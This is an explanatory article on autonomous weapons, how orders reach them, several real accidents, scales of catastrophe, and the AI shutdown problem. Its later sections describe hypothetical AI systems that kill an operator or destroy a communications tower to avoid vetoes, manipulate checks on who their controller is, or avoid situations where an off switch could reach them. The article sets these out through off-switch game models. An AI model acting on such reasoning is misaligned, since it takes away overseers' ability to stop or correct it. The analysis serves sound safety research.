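# Autonomous weapons that ignore instructions, and whether they could cause human extinction

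## Autonomous weapons, the orders they receive, and degrees of catastrophe

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple autonomous weapons for decades. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, they have begun to use cheaper and more mobile ones, some of which nobody can contact after launch. This has heightened an older worry that a weapon that picks its own targets might act against its operators' orders, and that they might have no way to stop it. Views differ widely on how bad the result could be. Some researchers count military AI among the possible causes of human extinction. Others expect the harm to stay close to the weapon, and still others think AI matters mainly because it could make older dangers, above all nuclear war, more likely or more severe.

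### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States agreed on the basic elements of a definition of autonomous weapons only in September 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva (Outlook India, 2026). In the meantime, most of the debate has relied on two definitions that barely differ. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, applies the term to weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), includes any weapon that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it.

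A person switches the weapon on or launches it, and its sensors begin to measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. Software compares these readings with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user has fixed a category of target in advance but does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike or exactly when and where it will happen.

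A weapon can be autonomous without AI. A landmine fits the ICRC's definition because the victim's weight sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. The Department of Defense's directive excludes mines and cyber weapons. This difference is legally important but has little bearing on the question of extinction.

Two other kinds of military technology often go under the same name in news reports. One is the remotely piloted drone, which an operator actively controls from somewhere else. Software may help to fly it or to pick out objects in the video, but a person chooses the target and fires. The other is software that only recommends targets. The magazine +972 and the Guardian have reported on two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, that generate and rank targets for a human to approve. The Israel Defense Forces reject that description and call Lavender a database for cross-referencing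 intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Either way, a person stands between the recommendation and the strike, and the ICRC does not count such tools as autonomous weapons. (Whether that person has the time or the information to disagree with the software is another matter.)

Autonomous weapons are hardest to distinguish from what the Department of Defense calls semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, even if they do their own tracking, timing and steering. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a missile that homes in on four tanks an operator has picked out is semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to search a valley for any tank of that model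 is autonomous. The airframe, camera and computer can be identical in both cases, and an observer on the ground cannot see the differences in the software and the human decision.

Autonomy is also separate from supervision. Many autonomous weapons have an operator who watches them work and can cancel an attack. People in the field call this having a human "on the loop", whereas a human "in the loop" must approve each strike. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no American rule requires a human always to be in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite one. The US directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which permits a weapon that fires without an operator's approval.

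### How an order reaches the weapon

An instruction here means anything the people responsible for a system tell it to do or not to do. It may be a command, a standing rule, a setting for one mission or an order to stop. A commander might, for example, want to keep enemy armour away from a bridge overnight without harming a nearby village.

The commander's staff first turn this wish into settings. They choose a type of target, draw an area on a map, and set the hours in which the weapon may strike. According to Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in June 2020 listed such settings first among three types of control over autonomous weapons. Technicians then load what the weapon needs to apply these settings, such as terrain images for navigation and a recognition program trained on pictures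 of tanks. Much can be lost at this stage. The commander's concern for the village may survive only as a line on the map, and if a family drives a tractor across that line, nothing in the settings reflects what the commander would have wanted.

After launch, operators usually send new orders to a weapon by radio, and the weapon sends back video and status reports over the same link. This link is the weakest part of the route an order takes. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. To get around this, both armies have tried drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, drones that relay signals through neighbouring drones, and drones that operate without a link. Without a link, the enemy has no signal to jam or use to locate the operator, but the operator cannot change the weapon's orders.

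After launch, an autonomous weapon's behaviour depends on its onboard program. An attack is a sequence of steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: detecting an object, tracking it, identifying it, ranking it against other targets, timing the shot and guiding the munition in. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, described how the American military came to field munitions that complete this sequence by themselves once a person has fired them (CNAS, 2021). An instruction affects the sequence only if the program has some way to carry it out. A weapon that cannot recognise civilians cannot follow the order "Do not fire if civilians are close", however clearly the commander put it.

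Suppose that a truce takes effect twenty minutes after launch. Someone has to learn of it, realise that the weapon is still flying and send an order to abort. The link has to carry that order, and the program has to accept it as genuine and act on it before the weapon finds a tank. If any step fails, the weapon will not be stopped. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for switching its weapons off, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the directive to be revised within 90 days and reviewed every year. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Operators have little chance to do either after launching a weapon with no link. That need not amount to loss of control, which here means that the responsible people can no longer stop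 or correct a system in time to prevent serious harm. If the truce never comes and the weapon hits a tank, the missing link has caused no harm.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

Weapons that need no guidance after launch date back more than 70 years, to Second World War torpedoes that homed in on sound, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023). The chapter also notes that dozens of countries have for years defended their warships with guns that can automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles. Similar systems protect armoured vehicles. According to the ICRC, militaries typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in position, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene, with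 mines the main exception.

The ICRC also warns that these limits are loosening, and the evidence from Ukraine supports the warning. Both sides there have flown drones with machine vision for two years. An operator finds and marks a target, then software takes over for the last seconds of the attack, so jamming no longer saves the target. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. One Ukrainian firm sells a module that adds this ability to another maker's drone for as little as $150, and says it raises hit rates two to five times. Ukraine also has interceptor drones that steer themselves into incoming attack drones after an operator has selected the target and given the command.

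In all these cases a person still picks the target, so the weapons are semi-autonomous in American terminology. Some Russian drones have more autonomy. Investigators concluded that one without any radio link to its operators chose its own target in a July 2026 strike that killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Its computer was a consumer model priced from $249.

The largest militaries are building more elaborate systems. The US Air Force has ordered two designs of uncrewed jet into production and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, at a target price near $30 million each. In October 2026 the pilot of a crewed fighter gave one of these jets general tactical directions in flight, and its software carried them out. Chinese state television has shown a single soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones that coordinate with one another. Neither demonstration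 shows a weapon choosing whom to kill. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Bloomberg report as published by NDTV, also disclosed a targeting doctrine, approved in April, that predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require complete autonomy.

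### Degrees of catastrophe

Writers on this subject move easily from accidents to human extinction, so this table uses numbers to show how much the two differ in scale. The figures for the two lowest levels are rough because no standard exists for them.

| Level | Deaths | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Local accident | One to several hundred | One place, one incident or a few |
| Mass killing | Thousands to hundreds of thousands, or more within one region | None |
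| Global catastrophe | At least one million | Across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years |
| Existential catastrophe | No fixed number | Extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects |
| Extinction | Everyone, a little over eight billion people | No survivors |

The threshold for a global catastrophe used here comes from Maas and colleagues, who concede that any such line is open to challenge. In an earlier and influential attempt to draw one, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković held that an event with ten million deaths, or ten trillion dollars of economic loss, would qualify and that one with 10,000 deaths might not. They left the range in between open. That gap matters for weapons, though it makes little difference for most of the dangers that researchers of global risk study, where the expected deaths run to hundreds of millions. A drone war that killed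 two million people on three continents would be a global catastrophe by Maas and colleagues' lower threshold but an unsettled case by the older one. If the same deaths all occurred in one country, Maas and colleagues would not count them as global, because their definition also has a geographical condition.

One million deaths, the threshold for a global catastrophe, is about one person in every 8,000 now alive. Extinction would kill thousands of times more people, so evidence for the smaller event is weak evidence for the larger. Existential catastrophe is defined by permanence rather than by the number of deaths. A war that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Irreversible rule by an AI system would qualify even if the takeover killed comparatively few people.

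### The argument in four premises

The case that disobedient weapons could end humanity needs four things to be true:

1. Autonomous weapons could act against the instructions of the people responsible for them.
2. Those people could not stop the weapons in time.
3. The harm would grow to a global scale.
4. It would kill everyone, or end humanity's prospects for good.

Each premise can be true without the next one being true. An anti-missile gun may lock on to a friendly aircraft against every rule its crew has set, but the crew may still cancel the attack. A drone without a radio link cannot be recalled after launch, but if it carries a single warhead, its direct damage is limited to one explosion. A war that killed ten million people across several continents would be a global catastrophe by either threshold, but more than 99.8 percent of humanity would survive.

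In terms of probability, the chance of the whole sequence is the chance of the first premise, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

If each of these probabilities were one in ten, a figure used only for illustration, their product would be one in ten thousand. Anyone who has worked with software might find the first premise obvious, but they could accept it and still think extinction very unlikely.

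Much of the expert disagreement concerns the third premise. Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons will pose a global catastrophic risk in the near term, given their cost and the limits on how many can be built. They consider the use of AI in and around nuclear forces significantly more dangerous. However, a disobedient weapon could also cause the harm in the third premise indirectly, if a mistaken strike set off escalation, the growth of a conflict in violence or scope, and people with larger arsenals then used them. The four premises do not cover the separate danger of obedient weapons in the hands of someone who wants a massacre.

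Multiplying the four chances also hides the fact that they depend on why the weapon disobeyed. A faulty sensor does not help a drone evade its operators, find more ammunition or spread the damage, so each later premise has to come true for a separate reason. A highly capable AI system pursuing a goal at odds with its orders might work to make several of them true at once.

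## How a weapon comes to act against an instruction

When people say that a machine "went rogue" or "ignored orders", they can mean several different failures. Someone may have sent a command by mistake, the system may have misread its surroundings, a part may have broken, or the operators may have been unable to reach it. An enemy may also have fed it false information or false orders. All of these count here as malfunctions if the system acts against its operators' wishes but has no goal that conflicts with theirs. Malfunction differs from refusal, where a system declines an instruction because someone designed or trained it to, and from resistance, where a system acts to keep an order from taking effect because the order conflicts with a goal it is pursuing.

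### The control loop

Safety engineers often describe a machine and the people in charge of it as a loop. A controller, such as an operator or a commander, forms a picture of what the machine is doing and chooses a command. The command travels by some route, which engineers call the actuator, and changes what the machine does. Information about the result returns to the controller by another route, called the sensor. For a remotely piloted drone, the actuator could be a radio transmitter and the sensor the video on the operator's screen. (The camera that an autonomous drone uses to find targets is part of the machine in this scheme, because no person need ever see its pictures.)

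Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, applied this model to systems that contain AI. They borrowed the method from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose work is well established in safety-critical industries. The analyst first asks which commands could lead to harm. A command may be missing when it is needed, given when it isn't needed, given at the wrong time, or kept up for the wrong length of time. The analyst then works back around the loop to find out why. Much depends on the controller's understanding of the machine, since an operator who misunderstands what it is doing can give a clear order that makes things worse.

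Barrett and colleagues point out that a loop can produce an unsafe command even when every part of it works properly, so the method does not assume that anything has broken. It locates a failure but does not estimate how likely it is, and they do not claim that it finds every hazard. Their worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, so applying the method to weapons goes somewhat beyond what they tested.

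### A command sent by mistake

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, an unarmed US Navy drone boat capsized the boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that was then two months from its deadline for delivering thousands of air and sea drones. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), as excerpted by the blog Isegoria. It goes as follows:

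1. The crews put the drone's engine in neutral, turned off its autonomy mode and tied it to the towboat. They were supposed to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea.
2. An operator on the dock accidentally sent the drone a message that disabled its safety lock. The lock was there to stop the boat from switching into autonomy mode.
3. Autonomy mode came on. In this mode the software had to keep the boat 80 metres away from all other objects, and the nearest object was the towboat at the other end of the line.
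4. The drone lurched forward and sped away, still tied on. It accelerated and slowed by turns, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water.
5. The drone turned back and came towards the overturned boat at speed. The captain of another towboat steered into its path, and a third boat pulled the man out. About three minutes had passed since the drone first moved.

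The 80-metre rule makes sense on open water, but a boat on a short towline cannot satisfy it, because each attempt to get away drags the other boat along. That explains the first dash, but not why the drone finally headed towards the object it was supposed to avoid. Manson writes that the reasons for this remain unclear.

In terms of the loop, the boat carried out a command that nobody needed at the time. The crews wanted the boat to stay inert under tow, but only a mode setting and a lock kept it that way, and the message removed the lock. Feedback was also poor. The Navy later changed the boats to display their mode prominently, which suggests that people nearby had found it hard to tell which mode a boat was in. The towboat's captain had the most urgent need to stop the drone but had no way to take control of it. Control lay with people who were not on the towboat. Two months earlier,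 the local naval base had told residents that authorised personnel would steer such boats remotely in and out of the harbour (Verbis, 2025, *Increase in Small Boat Activity, around Naval Base Ventura County, Local Harbors*).

Operator error may not have been the only cause of the June accident. A Navy spokesperson told reporters that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not respond when asked whether a person or a technical fault had produced it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. In August 2025 the newspaper Dawn carried a report in which a person with direct knowledge blamed both human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The same person gave this explanation for a second accident a few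 weeks later, when a drone boat hit another that had stalled, then vaulted over the stalled boat's deck. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software in the June accident, said that the operator who caused it was not an employee. The safety investigation led to a physical button that blocks such accidental commands, but the button would not fix a fault in how two programs exchange messages.

### An aircraft mistaken for a missile

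Patriot is an American air defence system with a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three aircrew.

The Tornado had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

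The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found no single cause for the Patriot battery's shooting down of the aircraft. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, though the crew needed only those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the airmen no warning. The battery had not loaded a simpler, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and to trust the system. Had this crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The ministry also lists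 "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, by which it means that the battery was working largely cut off from headquarters. The crew made the decision to fire and complied with its rules for self-defence.

Scott McCarthy later analyzed the accident with Leveson's method in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention in Ground Based Missile Systems* (2013). McCarthy noted that the battery relied on one source of identification, the encrypted IFF signal, which failed. The airmen thought they were identifying themselves as friendly, while the soldiers thought a missile was about to hit them. Neither group received the feedback that would have corrected its mistake.

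Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado with a precaution that contributed to the second shootdown. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units began to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Then electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

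So a misreading and a wrong command together caused the loss of the F/A-18. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. He also argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, similarly described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and recommended more control by operators.

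The Defense Science Board also explained why a small error rate was enough to cause shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Patriot's designers built it for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. If, for illustration, one in a million of these observations led to a launch, two million would produce two shootdowns. A crew could work for years without seeing an error this rare, so a clean record would not justify trusting the system.

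Patriot was also very good at its main task. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. Giving people more time and authority to object weakens the defence against targets like these. After the second accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. In Hawley's view, this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

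### A broken gun

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. The first press reports made the gun sound like an out-of-control robot. *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells while an officer tried and failed to stop it.

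According to the official account by the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for practice against ground targets. The crews had set them to manual, which meant aiming the barrel and clamping it in position. The gun at the far right jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one of its two barrels fired 15 to 20 shots along the row in under a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, cites a different version of the minister's account, in which the gun fired eight shells in two seconds.

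Some people suspected the software. Within days, Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, told New Scientist that it was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He suggested that a jammed shell might have gone off, ignited the ammunition and sent the turret spinning. It seems he was right that the failure was mechanical but wrong about the mechanism. The board of inquiry found that a connection had broken between the selector lever for the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways, according to Neo Semono's *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

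The damaged pins in other guns make the mechanical explanation fairly convincing. They also show that many guns shared the defect, although only one is known to have killed anyone. The finding that nobody was negligent is harder to assess. Richard Young, a defence technology executive quoted by Engelbrecht, said the available information suggested that the end-stops, barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, were missing. He believed they would have prevented the deaths. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, asked why other safety pins had not held the gun either, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. He was demanding publication of a completed report that the defence force proposed to explain only to the minister, in person. The public summary identifies the part that broke but does not explain why nothing else stopped the gun.

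Here the crew's instruction was physical. They aimed the gun and clamped it in place, but the metal gave way. No message could have arrived in time to help. The gun had no part in choosing its targets, but it killed more people than either Patriot battery or the drone boat.

### A drone that nobody could call back

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have had no command link, rather than a faulty one. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, presents evidence from Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. The drones they examined carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the six or so that attacked that day was transmitting. Their computers were unencrypted, so specialists could see the terrain images stored for navigation and code showing what sorts of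 object the software would recognise and attack.

The missing antennas would not prove much alone, because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without a link could follow a preprogrammed route. The case for autonomous targeting depends on the code, and what is publicly known about the code comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, though in Rzeczpospolita's version she added the condition that the findings hold up. The findings are plausible and consistent with several kinds of physical evidence, but outsiders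 have not been able to check every step.

If the investigators are right, operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, 14 kilometres from the front line, and left the software to pick the exact target on arrival. The software had probably learned to look for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone failed to get round a building next to the station. It hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

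The operators sent the drone to attack a petrol station in a city, and it attacked and missed. Nothing in the account shows that it broke a rule they had set, or that they tried to call it off. The case matters because they could not have called it off. After launch, they could no longer change what they had decided, which engineers call open-loop control. This is fine for a toaster, where little changes in two minutes, but much riskier for a weapon flying into a city.

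A link would have let an operator change the order but given them no reason to, so it might not have saved the three people. An operator watching the video might have seen them and turned the weapon away, or might have steered it around the building and hit the propane tanks.

More weapons like this are likely. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing them around Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and a former Ukrainian defence minister says Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza.

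### An enemy in the loop

An enemy can deliberately cause the kinds of failure that happened by accident in the cases above, for example by deceiving the machine. Suppose a drone is flying to an ammunition depot by satellite navigation, and the defenders transmit imitation satellite signals that shift its calculated position by two kilometres. The software corrects the course to fit the false position, takes the drone to the wrong place and attacks the first object there that matches its target profile. The operators' order arrived intact and the program carried it out. Any status reports the drone still sends will show it on course, because it calculates them from the same false position.

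Electronic attack of this general kind has already changed how weapons work. The Russian V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians, Marking Ominous Shift in Modern Warfare* reports that Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is probably because Ukraine has been so effective at disrupting GPS-guided weapons. Defenders can't mislead camera navigation with a fake satellite signal, but they can try smoke, decoys or altered landmarks.

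The other way is to impersonate the controller. A machine that accepts orders over a link needs to check who sent them, and Barrett and colleagues include this check among the things that can fail. In their unusual scenario, an AI system manipulates the check to treat its real controller as an impostor. Their detailed analysis leaves out hostile people, but an enemy could exploit the same weakness to make the machine accept a forged order or reject a genuine one.

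The accidents suggest that an enemy might need little to cause similar failures. One message unlocked the drone boat, and stray interference was enough to make a Patriot radar show a missile that did not exist. Anyone who could reproduce either effect at will might be able to repeat it on many units of the same type.

Designers have to trade off making a weapon easy to stop against protecting it from enemy signals. If every drone boat in the harbour had accepted a stop signal from anyone nearby, the towboat's captain could perhaps have halted the drone before it capsized his boat. But an enemy with the same transmitter could then have halted a whole fleet. Strict checks block the enemy, but they can also block a legitimate person who has the wrong equipment or an expired code. Removing the link, as the designers of the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did, protects the weapon from forged orders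 but also prevents it from receiving real ones.

### Whether any of these machines disobeyed

How a weapon comes to act against an instruction depends partly on which instruction we mean. In the table below, "understood" means only that the machine's program or settings contained a correct version of what people wanted.

| Case | What the responsible people wanted | Received? | Understood? | Able to take effect? |
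|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone boat | Stay inactive under tow | Yes, as a mode setting and a lock | Yes, until the mistaken message | Not once the lock was off |
| Tornado | Do not fire on friendly aircraft | Yes, as recognition criteria and an IFF check | Poorly, as the criteria were too broad | Not with the aircraft's IFF dead and the crew trusting the screen |
| F/A-18 | Get ready, but do not fire yet | Yes | No, as "ready" led straight to firing in automatic mode | Only if someone aborted the interceptor in flight |
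| South African gun | Stay pointed at the target | Yes, by aiming and clamping | The gun had nothing to interpret | Not after the part broke |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Attack something at the petrol station | Yes, before launch | Apparently | In part, as it flew there and missed |
| Deceived drone (imaginary) | Attack the depot | Yes | Yes | Not with a false position |

These machines either carried out a command or a program that people had given them, or physically broke. None of them disobeyed in the everyday sense, which means understanding an order and doing something else. Only the drone boat's turn back towards the man in the water remains unexplained, and a conflict between two pieces of software would be a much more ordinary explanation for it than a motive.

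The first premise of the argument for extinction requires only action against a standing rule or a setting, which is weaker than disobedience. Both Patriot shootdowns and the gun meet that test, as does the boat, although it carried no weapon. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which has had the most attention as a sign of machines escaping human control, does not meet it on the evidence so far.

One can object that this is a quibble about words, since it made no difference to the crew of the Tornado whether a computer had rebelled or had applied a badly chosen rule. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful version of this objection. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant,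 and at what level. The captain of the towboat lost control completely for three minutes, while the Navy kept enough control over the exercise as a whole to stop it.

The objection is right about harm and responsibility. Calling something a malfunction should not make the deaths count for less, or excuse whoever set the criteria too broadly. But the objection does not help much in predicting what happens next. Inspectors could find the damaged pins in the South African guns, the Army could retrain Patriot crews, and the Navy could fit a button. Such repairs can go wrong because people miss something, as happened with the order to keep launchers on standby. People trying to repair a system that was pursuing a goal against their wishes would also have to deal with how it responded.

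## Systems that put the mission above an order to stop

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain about a drone that had attacked its operator in a simulation. The drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final yes or no to each attack. Training had taught it that destroying a site was the preferred outcome, so when the operator said no, it "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said, according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. According to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, after the drone was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using.

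None of this had happened, even in a simulation. On 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. In a statement published by Gizmodo, Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment," and added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

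We can check the thought experiment's reasoning, though it isn't evidence of what drones do. Suppose the designers award 10 points for each missile site destroyed, and nothing else affects the score. There are ten sites, and the operator forbids four of the attacks. The drone scores 60 if it obeys and 100 if no veto reaches it. Software that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick one that keeps the veto from reaching it, even without malice or a wish to live. A penalty for killing the operator rules out one such plan but still allows an attack on the tower, and the designers would have to think of every other such plan in advance.

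The story depends on some odd design choices. The designers would have to award points for strikes that the operator had forbidden. If only approved strikes counted, a drone without an operator would score nothing, though a drone with an operator might still gain by misleading them into approving more strikes. The simulation would also have to let the drone attack the operator and the tower.

The general argument is older than Hamilton's talk. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off unless its designers took special precautions. The robot would resist because it can't win games while it is off. Researchers later proved mathematically that keeping options open is the better strategy for most possible goals in many settings where a system can be shut down.

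Philosophers dispute how much follows from this. Clark acknowledges Dmitri Gallow's finding that if we picked a machine's desires at random, we should not think it more likely than not to act to preserve itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have several goals, which could include respecting people's wishes. Survival might help with one goal and conflict with another, so we can't predict what the machine will do without knowing how much it prioritizes each goal.

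### Why a machine might accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would gain by leaving its off switch alone. The game has one machine, one person and one possible action. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure whether the action is good.

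Suppose the action is a strike. There is a 0.8 probability that the target is a tank, which would make the strike worth +10, and a 0.2 probability that it is a bus, which would make the strike worth −20. If the strike is forbidden, the value is 0.

| Machine's choice | If the strike is good | If the strike is bad | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
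| Ask an operator who is always right | +10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Ask an operator who vetoes every bad strike and 60 percent of good ones | +4 on average | 0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the operator is always right, the machine doubles its score by asking, because the operator blocks the bad strikes and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting without asking, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The machine loses nothing by asking and learns from the answer whether the action is good, which helps even when it is already fairly confident.

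Real operators make mistakes. If the operator vetoes a share *v* of the good strikes, asking is worth 8 × (1 − *v*), which falls below 4 once *v* passes one half. An operator with strict rules and poor video might well veto more than half of them.

The choice between acting and asking depends heavily on the machine's confidence. If it is 99 percent sure that the strike is good, acting is worth 9.7 and asking a perfect operator is worth 9.9. Acting becomes the better choice if the operator wrongly vetoes just over 2 percent of good strikes. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by asking and loses from any mistaken veto. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later extension of the game, likewise found that a machine overseen by a fallible person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

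A machine is sometimes right to ignore an order to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Designers can't safely make a machine as unsure of what people want as they like, because too much doubt would leave it unable to choose useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that their model, the off-switch game, leaves out other sources of information. A machine that could learn what people want from another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide what to do.

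### How the incentive to obey can fail

The machine in this game has a good goal and only lacks information. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the goal contains an error. In the strike example, suppose a programmer drops a minus sign, so that hitting a bus counts as +20. Acting is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12, while asking a perfect operator is still worth 8. The machine is as uncertain as before about what it will hit, but the operator would veto the bus strikes, which the machine now scores highest.

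This is a serious objection, because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. Carey proposes hard-coding the machine to shut down on command instead of relying on its judgement, using one small module that engineers can check thoroughly. In Carey's model this works unless the machine can avoid situations where the command could reach it. For example, a faulty drone might score more by flying where its radio has no reception.

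The game also assumes that the operator knows everything the machine knows, but a drone over its target may have a much better view than a person watching video that keeps cutting out. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The code is equally likely to be for an old operating system or a new one, and only the assistant knows which. The person's computer is equally likely to run either system, and only the person knows which. Code for the old system scores +3 on that system and −1 on the new one. Code for the new system scores +5 on that system and −5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer.

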